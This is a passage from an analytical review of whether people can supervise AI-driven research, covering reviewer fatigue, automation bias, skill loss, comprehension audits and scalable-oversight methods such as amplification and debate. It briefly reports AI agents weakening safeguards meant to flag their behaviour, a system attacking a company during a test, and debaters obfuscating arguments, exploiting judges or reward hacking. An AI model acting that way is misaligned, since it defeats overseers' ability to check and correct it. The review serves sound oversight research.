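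Some researchers admit that they no longer review AI work closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand the work they approve.

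### Twice the output with the same share of reversals

Reading less of the work would be a smaller problem if its quality did not suffer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted did not rise.

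This result is reassuring about obvious failures. Developers often revert a change because it broke something, so a collapse in quality would probably have raised the share of changes reverted. The result also counts against the idea that any increase in volume must overwhelm reviewers.

But developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty, and its developers eventually find and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 faulty changes remain. If output doubles to 2,000 changes, 120 of them faulty, and the busier developers find and revert only a third of the faulty ones, the revert rate is still 2%, but 80 faulty changes remain.

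These invented numbers show that the share of reversals can stay the same while the number of undiscovered faults quadruples, though nothing in the study suggests that this happened. Developers may also fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and a security hole may cause no trouble until someone exploits it.

Reversals would be an even weaker measure for research. A program with a bug may crash, but an experiment with a misleading control group produces a normal-looking graph, so nobody has a reason to withdraw the result until another experiment contradicts it.

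### Why people stop noticing errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with asking people to watch machines. Engineers automate the parts of a job that a machine can do, and leave an operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets out of practice because the machine does the work, yet the failures are the unusual cases that need the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking them is poorly placed to say which are wrong. This second argument is an early version of premise 4.

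Attention declines quickly even when the task is simple. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. This happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

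People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. If the same applies to reviewing AI work, a more reliable system will make fewer errors, but its reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

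People also tend to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right.

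On six occasions the aid omitted something that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, but students with it did so only 59% of the time. On another six occasions the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

These students were able to do the job, since the group without the aid did it almost perfectly. They missed problems because they looked at the gauges less often, which is reasonable when the aid is nearly always right. They were novices with nothing at stake, but Mosier and colleagues later found similar lapses among professional pilots in a flight simulator.

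Reading code or a research paper is more varied than watching a dial, so the laboratory results may overstate how quickly a reviewer's attention declines. The results apply more directly to approving an agent's requests, since many agents ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who repeatedly approve such requests stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue.

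Experienced programmers take shortcuts too. According to research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, they often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions save a lot of time and are usually right, but they fail when review is most useful, such as when an agent departs from its plan or writes code that does only what the tests check.

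*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers keep approving the work, but their approval means less and less. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, so a lack of accidents doesn't show that a company's reviewers are keeping up.

### Whether supervising AI wears away the skill it requires

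Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at finding evidence, questioning explanations and noticing when something looks odd. Supervision depends on those habits, so people who rely on agents gradually become worse at checking their work.

The best experimental evidence concerns people who are still learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to learn a Python library none of them knew. They randomly assigned the programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without AI. The group that had worked alone averaged 67% and the group with the assistant averaged 50%. The difference was largest on questions about finding bugs, which is much of what a reviewer does.

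Programmers who used the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent a lot of time writing questions to it.

The programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, tended to do well on the quiz, while those who let it do everything did badly. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, an AI system can plausibly teach someone who wants to learn from it.

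Shen and Tamkin tested what people learned in one session, so their experiment does not show that experts lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics began using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

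Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. This is weaker evidence, since we would expect less brain activity when AI does the writing. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) mention a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals in which those with more confidence in AI reported making less effort to think critically. They add that the survey doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

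The most worrying part of the argument is that training could make human review less careful. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training AI on their approval will produce more work of that kind, which the next reviewer is less likely to check closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it in a working research laboratory.

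One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas a person using an agent is expected to authorise the actions it takes. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough while agents keep changing. Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows that the loss of skill is permanent. A pilot who is out of practice can train in a simulator, and a programmer can spend a day a week writing code by hand.

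Skill loss matters most for review that takes a lot of skill. Someone who has forgotten how to prove theorems can still run a proof checker. But a supervisor who judges whether an experiment tested the right thing probably learned to do so by running experiments, and a new researcher who delegates every experiment to AI may never learn. A laboratory could have capable reviewers today and nobody to replace them in ten years.

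### What reviewers need to do the job well

Researchers who study human oversight take the fairly hopeful view that people often supervise badly because their jobs are badly designed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a supervisor must be able to recognise when action is needed and to take it. This requires knowledge of the task, information about what the system is doing, enough time, clear responsibilities and real power to intervene. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates only an illusion of control.

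Suppose a reviewer receives a 4,000-line change to a training program an hour before the training run starts. They have not seen the experiments behind the change, and they will have to explain any delay to their manager. They will probably approve the change, however capable they are. If the company gave the same reviewer two days, the full experimental records and the right to postpone the run, they might find a serious mistake.

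Reviewers often lack the information they need to check AI work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. The developers of 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run. Without those, a reviewer can see how a system works but cannot tell whether it got a result by running the same experiment 30 times and reporting the best one.

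AI agents could be easier to supervise than human researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce extensive logs of their actions and reasoning, and that employers can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for people. However, the agents must not be able to alter these records. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

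More information also takes more time to read, so companies have to choose what people look at. Celik and Al-Hashimi offer a useful way to decide, based on "verification debt", the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unchecked idea that everyone treats as a guess creates no debt until someone builds an experiment on it. They suggest mapping which claims depend on which others, and stopping at "decision gates" until someone has checked the claims that the next step needs or explicitly accepted the risk.

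Reviewers could then skip a system's failed attempts unless a later decision depended on them. The approach works less well when many claims depend on each other, because one correction can reopen dozens of questions. For example, the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company revised 14 other manuscripts the same day and made further corrections later in October.

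Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers can write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it is less likely to sway them. Agents can present a complete piece of work for review instead of interrupting every few minutes. Managers can rotate reviewers, give them breaks and avoid rewarding them for the number of approvals. Companies can also choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the result.

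Planted errors are especially useful because they measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they noticed. In the previous section's example, reviewers found about two of 18 subtle mistakes. If the same reviewers had caught two of 20 equally subtle planted errors, they could have estimated that they were catching a tenth of such mistakes and that there were about 20 real ones. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers keep noticing them.

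Testing reviewers with planted errors works only for errors that someone can think of. Nobody can plant a mistake that the whole field would make, so a good score does not show that reviewers would catch a shared false assumption. People may also dislike the measures that help them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much, and warn that managers could use records of reviewers' behaviour to judge their productivity.

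Evidence that individual measures help is stronger than evidence that a whole programme of them would keep up with AI research. Mosier and colleagues found that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. Nobody has yet run a trial that asks two groups of AI researchers to find the same planted mistakes, with one group reviewing as usual and the other given more time, better records and authority to stop the work.

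### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to test directly whether people understand the AI work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model learns, and question the people who directed and accepted it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate in an oral examination.

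The auditors first study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. They then arrange a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or write answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what they did, why, and how it could fail.

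The team needs to understand the design, the software and the research process thoroughly, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows. A team could therefore pass even if the contribution had made a model deceptive for reasons no one understands.

If a team fails the test, the company would have to pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on the contribution until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not be punished, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to bluff. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that makes continued development depend on such a test.

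The auditors cannot question everyone about everything, so they rely partly on random samples. If a share *f* of contributions is not understood, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

With *f* at 5% and 45 audits, each audit has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that all 45 find nothing is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.099, which leaves a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The number of audits rises quickly as failures become rarer:

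| Share not understood | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues give the figures for the first three rows, and the last row uses the same formula. At 90 minutes each, 45 meetings would take 67.5 hours, plus the auditors' preparation. A company with thousands of employees could easily spare that much time every quarter.

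The calculation assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If a confident team can fool the auditors three times in ten, only 3.5% of audits would reveal a failure, and the company would need 65 audits for the same 90% chance. It also assumes that the audits are independent. If the auditors examine several contributions from each of a few teams, they learn less than from 45 separate choices, because teammates tend to have the same habits.

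Random audits can reveal that a company no longer fully understands its own research, but they are likely to miss any particular mistake. Suppose a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and does not understand 50 of them. Auditing 45 contributions at random would find about two of the 50 on average. If just one contribution is dangerous, the auditors have a 4.5% chance of choosing it. To catch a mistake like that, they would have to look first at the most important work and at changes that nobody seems to have read.

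Bodkin and colleagues also report signs that people are reading less of the code. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose up to June 2026, while human review comments per line fell. Code from automated accounts that submit in bulk received far fewer comments per line.

Comments per line are only a rough measure of reviewers' attention, though. If AI writes a function in 200 lines that a person would have written in 100, and the reviewer makes two comments either way, the rate halves even though the reviewer was just as careful. Software may also have fixed the small faults that people used to comment on. Open-source projects may also differ from the private ones where companies build their most capable models.

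Outside auditors would need access to those private projects. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators who will see much of what its own risk assessors see. These evaluators could carry out comprehension audits if Anthropic agreed, but the main tasks it describes are verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and tracking metrics such as Claude's share of the work.

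Even perfect audits would show only that people understand the work. A team could explain every detail of ten safety studies and still miss an assumption that all ten share.

### Human limits and company choices

Some of these difficulties come from human cognitive limits. People cannot pay close attention to a dull task for hours, they read slowly, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A company can compensate for limited attention and slow reading by hiring more reviewers and giving them shorter shifts. Limited working memory is harder to overcome by adding staff, because ten people who each read a tenth of a project may all miss a contradiction between two of the parts.

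Much of the shortfall comes from decisions about how many agents to run and how many people should check them. Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since a company may neglect checks it could carry out. For example, automation could give researchers more time to supervise, but they may use that time to develop more capable models, which then need more supervision.

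In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the choice makes sense for someone who wants to get research done, but it would leave fewer people to check much more work.

Companies can also pause training to improve oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release for two weeks after one of its systems attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environment and extended their monitoring. EconoTimes adds that the amount of work OpenAI's staff put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired people and moved others into this work.

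Slowing one project does not necessarily reduce the total amount of work to review. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments in August, the computing power it assigned to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving work to other models. To help reviewers, a limit on pace would have to cover all the work they review.

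If an hour of agent time takes 15 minutes to review properly, October's 45.6 agent-hours a day per researcher would need 11.4 hours of review, so a company would have to hire roughly one and a half full-time reviewers for each researcher. That would be expensive, but a company that spends billions on computing could pay for it if it could find enough qualified people. Running time had already grown elevenfold by October. If it did so again, each researcher would need about 16 reviewers, and the company would have to run fewer agents, leave most of the work unread or have AI systems do much of the checking.

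## Dividing hard questions into parts and judging debates

Someone who cannot judge a whole research project may still be able to judge a small part of it. Several methods of scalable oversight rely on this. Some use AI systems to answer the parts of a hard question, while others have two AI systems argue until they reach a point that a person can settle. If these methods work, premise 5 is false, because people could supervise work they cannot evaluate unaided.

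### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by putting easier questions to copies of an AI model and combining their answers. The model is then trained to predict the person's answer from the original question alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can score a design quickly, because its real effects may take ten years to appear. Instead, the person asks separate copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then weighs the answers and decides which design is better.

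The person then repeats the process with the improved model. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's answers to simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model also learns to answer. To save the person's time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

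Suppose the person always asks three subquestions, and the model imitates the results perfectly. After one round, the model can do what one person does alone. After two rounds, it can do the work of four people, the original person and three helpers. After three rounds, each helper also has three helpers, which makes 13 people, and after ten rounds the total is 29,524. Real models imitate imperfectly, but this example shows how a person who only handles small questions could train a model to answer very large ones.

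Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same rearrangement of 64 items is repeated many times. This question can be split in two because, for example, 32 repeats are the same as 16 repeats followed by another 16. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

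However, a short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The experiment shows that the training can work when a good way to split a question exists, but it doesn't show that people can find one for a research question.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, apply a similar idea to evaluating work. In ordinary reward modelling, a second model learns to predict people's ratings and supplies the rewards for training. To extend this to work that people cannot evaluate unaided, Leike and colleagues propose building up the ability to evaluate in stages:

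1. People rate work on a simple checking task, such as whether a summary matches an experiment's records. Developers use these ratings to train a helper.
2. The helper assists people in rating harder work, and developers use the new ratings to train a more capable system.
3. That system helps people evaluate the next one, and so on.

When an AI system writes a research paper, one helper might check that the system ran the experiments correctly, another that the result is new, and a third that the conclusions match the data. A person would combine their reports into a rating.

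The list of checks has to be complete. If nobody checks how the system chose its data, for example, training does not reward it for choosing fairly. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose the list and another could look for omissions.

Mistakes might also build up from one stage to the next. If each generation of helpers caught 95% of the errors that the previous generation would have caught, then after ten generations the helpers would catch only about 60% of the errors that the first would have caught. Leike and colleagues leave open whether developers can make the process correct itself instead.

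Both methods assume that hard questions split into parts a person can judge. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often do things that no member could do alone. They add that a split does not have to be efficient, because the model can learn from a team of its own copies as long as the team does slightly better than a single copy.

The assumption is weakest when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. If ten safety studies share a false premise, ten helpers could each correctly approve one study. The person would learn about the premise only if they thought to ask about it.

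### How debate works

Debate gives an opponent the job of finding the right question to ask. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
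4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Developers can train a single model by having it debate itself. The two sides may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare every beach and hotel, because each debater looks for the one point most likely to change the judge's mind.

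Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a story, while an honest opponent has to find only one flaw. Lies also tend to require more lies. In one of their examples, two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that a small area is a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the picture shows a dog, has to say that the area is a blade of grass. Alice can then point out that a blade of grass would continue above or below that area. In the end they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

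The claim is about what happens in practice, so it may be true for some questions and judges but not others. Irving and colleagues worry, for instance, that people may believe whatever fits their existing views.

### Finding one false step in 1,024

Suppose Alice presents a calculation with 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake.

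Bob can help the judge find the mistake much faster. Alice first has to state the value after step 512. Bob agrees with this value but not with the final result, so the mistake must come later. Alice then states the value after step 768. Bob disputes it, so the mistake is in steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten rounds the judge has to check only one of the 1,024 steps, step 700.

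Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so a calculation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds. The judge never has to keep the whole argument in mind, which would get around one of the human limits in premise 2. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. Following three is enough in theory, but they suspect real people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

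The method works only if Bob knows in every round which half contains the mistake and if the judge can check the last step.

### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the person with a program, *H*, that is fast in the sense used to define P and NP. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in P. If a single AI system offers it evidence, it can also check "yes" answers to the questions in NP. With two debaters taking turns, Alice wins on question *q* if:

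∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes

Alice can make a first statement *x*₁ such that, whatever reply *x*₂ Bob gives, she has a good next statement *x*₃, and so on until the judge accepts her answer.

If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. This class includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A beginner who cannot tell whether an opening move is good can still count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

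This result shows that a weak judge can in theory settle questions far beyond its own ability, but not that people can do so in practice. The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and say that experiments must determine whether debate works with people.

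### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving method fails if Bob knows that the calculation is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation, which it called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination. When an AI system makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the system, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the debate after that point. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

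Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors. She divides her claim in two, saying that there are no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

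If Bob had to guess in every round of the 1,024-step example, he would reach the false step once in 1,024 debates on average. He would need about 710 debates for an even chance of reaching it, so checking every step would be simpler.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics debates worried them more. A debater defending a wrong answer could make relevant claims that would be true if the answer were right, but that each have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After ten such claims, about five are probably false, but even the debater may not know which. With enough false claims to build on, a debater can support almost any answer.

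Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, which makes them look much like dishonest ones. The judge hears one debater say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that there is probably one somewhere. An expert may have good reason to be confident, such as having worked on hundreds of similar problems, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a lay person can check. This supports premise 5, because the honest system has the right answer and still cannot prove it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano think this problem also limits iterated amplification.

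### Writing the whole argument out

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then names the step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,024-step example, Bob reads all the steps and names step 700. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the honest side then needs only slightly more computing than the argument takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. When the judgements are clear-cut, the amount of human checking stays the same however long the argument is.

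The method also works for some judgements that people disagree about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

In this version, the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much a small shift in people's judgements could change the final answer. If *K* stays small as arguments get longer, a few judgements are enough. In a delicate argument, *K* can grow with the number of steps, and then the method no longer reduces the number of judgements people must make.

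A single debate of this kind guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise the 60% figure to about 98%.

The drawback is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is far too long to produce. For a large program, a full argument might have to explain how and why every line works.

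Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people answer some kinds of questions wrongly. In the caffeine example, the raters determine only whether most people would see a flaw in the study. If everyone has the same mistaken idea about good methodology, Alice can win by predicting the mistake.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similarly efficient methods in which a single AI system has to convince the judge. Many classic theorems about convincing a judge with a single system do not extend to arguments that rely on human judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing systems.

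### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes another response to the obfuscation problem, one that does not require anyone to find the flaw. The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. She splits that claim further, and the process continues until a human judges a claim directly.

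Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing by confusing Bob if she is equally confused. Bob can reject her argument by stating reasonable uncertainty about it, even if he cannot find the false claim.

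Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward low and takes only moderately more computing than she uses. They also proved that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is "stable". An argument has stability *ρ* if changing each smaller claim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

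For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether a majority do. To remove the majority, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies. If they choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of changing, and the conclusion always changes, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with ten essential steps fails if one step is false. If the false step is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has a 10% chance of changing, so *ρ* is 10.

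Training needs roughly *ρᵈ* debates to produce a useful signal, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With five splits, that is about 1,000 debates when *ρ* is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. To avoid accepting bad arguments, the method rejects some good ones, so Alice loses if every argument for her true answer is unstable.

| | **Original debate** | **Doubly-efficient debate** | **Prover-estimator debate** |
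|---|---|---|---|
| **What Alice provides** | An answer and short statements | A complete argument that people could check | Smaller claims, split further as needed |
| **What Bob must do** | Find the flaw, however long it takes | Find the flaw in the written argument | Give reasonable probabilities |
| **Main condition** | Perfect play | Someone can write the argument out | Alice has a stable argument |

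Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the proof and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected theorem guarantees that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing it requires already knowing the true answers. Developers would therefore have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

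The guarantees about Bob also hold only on average over many questions. This suits training, where an occasional wrong reward does little harm, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe. Prover-estimator debate therefore reduces the obfuscation problem for some arguments but does not eliminate it.

### Experiments with judges who lacked information

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge did not have. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They used images of handwritten digits and an AI judge that could see only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the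 time if it did not.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long stories. The debaters were AI models that could read the story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

These gains are large, but the judges needed help because they had not read the story. Someone who had read it could have answered many of the questions unaided. The results show that two opposed debaters can pass on information honestly enough for a judge to use it, which helps when there is too much work to read. They are weak evidence about whether debate can make up for limits on what people can understand.

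Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge arguments made by stronger ones. When only the debaters could see the source text, judges did better with debate than when they answered directly. The results were mixed on questions about subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

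### Experiments with less capable judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment with people, in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. The researchers recruited 507 people for several tests on little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges first chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

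Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that an opponent helps, though judges who read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time.

Combining the judges' votes helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements reached that level.

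These judges mostly lacked knowledge. One topic was the history of supersonic aircraft, and a person could have looked up whether such planes ever carried paying passengers. The experiment is closer to the supervision problem than an experiment with a hidden story, but it doesn't show that people can judge reasoning that is too hard for them.

Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing. Developers would use AI judges for most debates in training because having people judge every one would be too expensive.

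| Experiment | Judge | What the judge mainly lacked | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | Most of the image | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The story | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Specialist knowledge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
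| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Some of the debaters' ability | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Much of the debaters' ability | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains in the table are largest where the judge lacked information. The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but there is no good reason to expect the 2024 results to carry over to a judge who has read all the material and still does not understand it.

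The size of the gap in ability also matters. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker AI model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would win about ten games for each loss, the weaker model succeeded 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success fell in all four games as the stronger model improved.

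### Training models to debate

Debate is meant to be a training method, but in many of the experiments nobody had trained the models to win debates. Training could make honest arguments better, or it could teach debaters to exploit the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. In the debate, one model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and a weaker model decides which is right. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

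This is some of the best evidence against premise 5, because the judge could see the whole problem and solution and was just worse at mathematics. But critics may also learn to fool the judge. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers could detect this because they knew the right answers, which they would not know when supervising new research.

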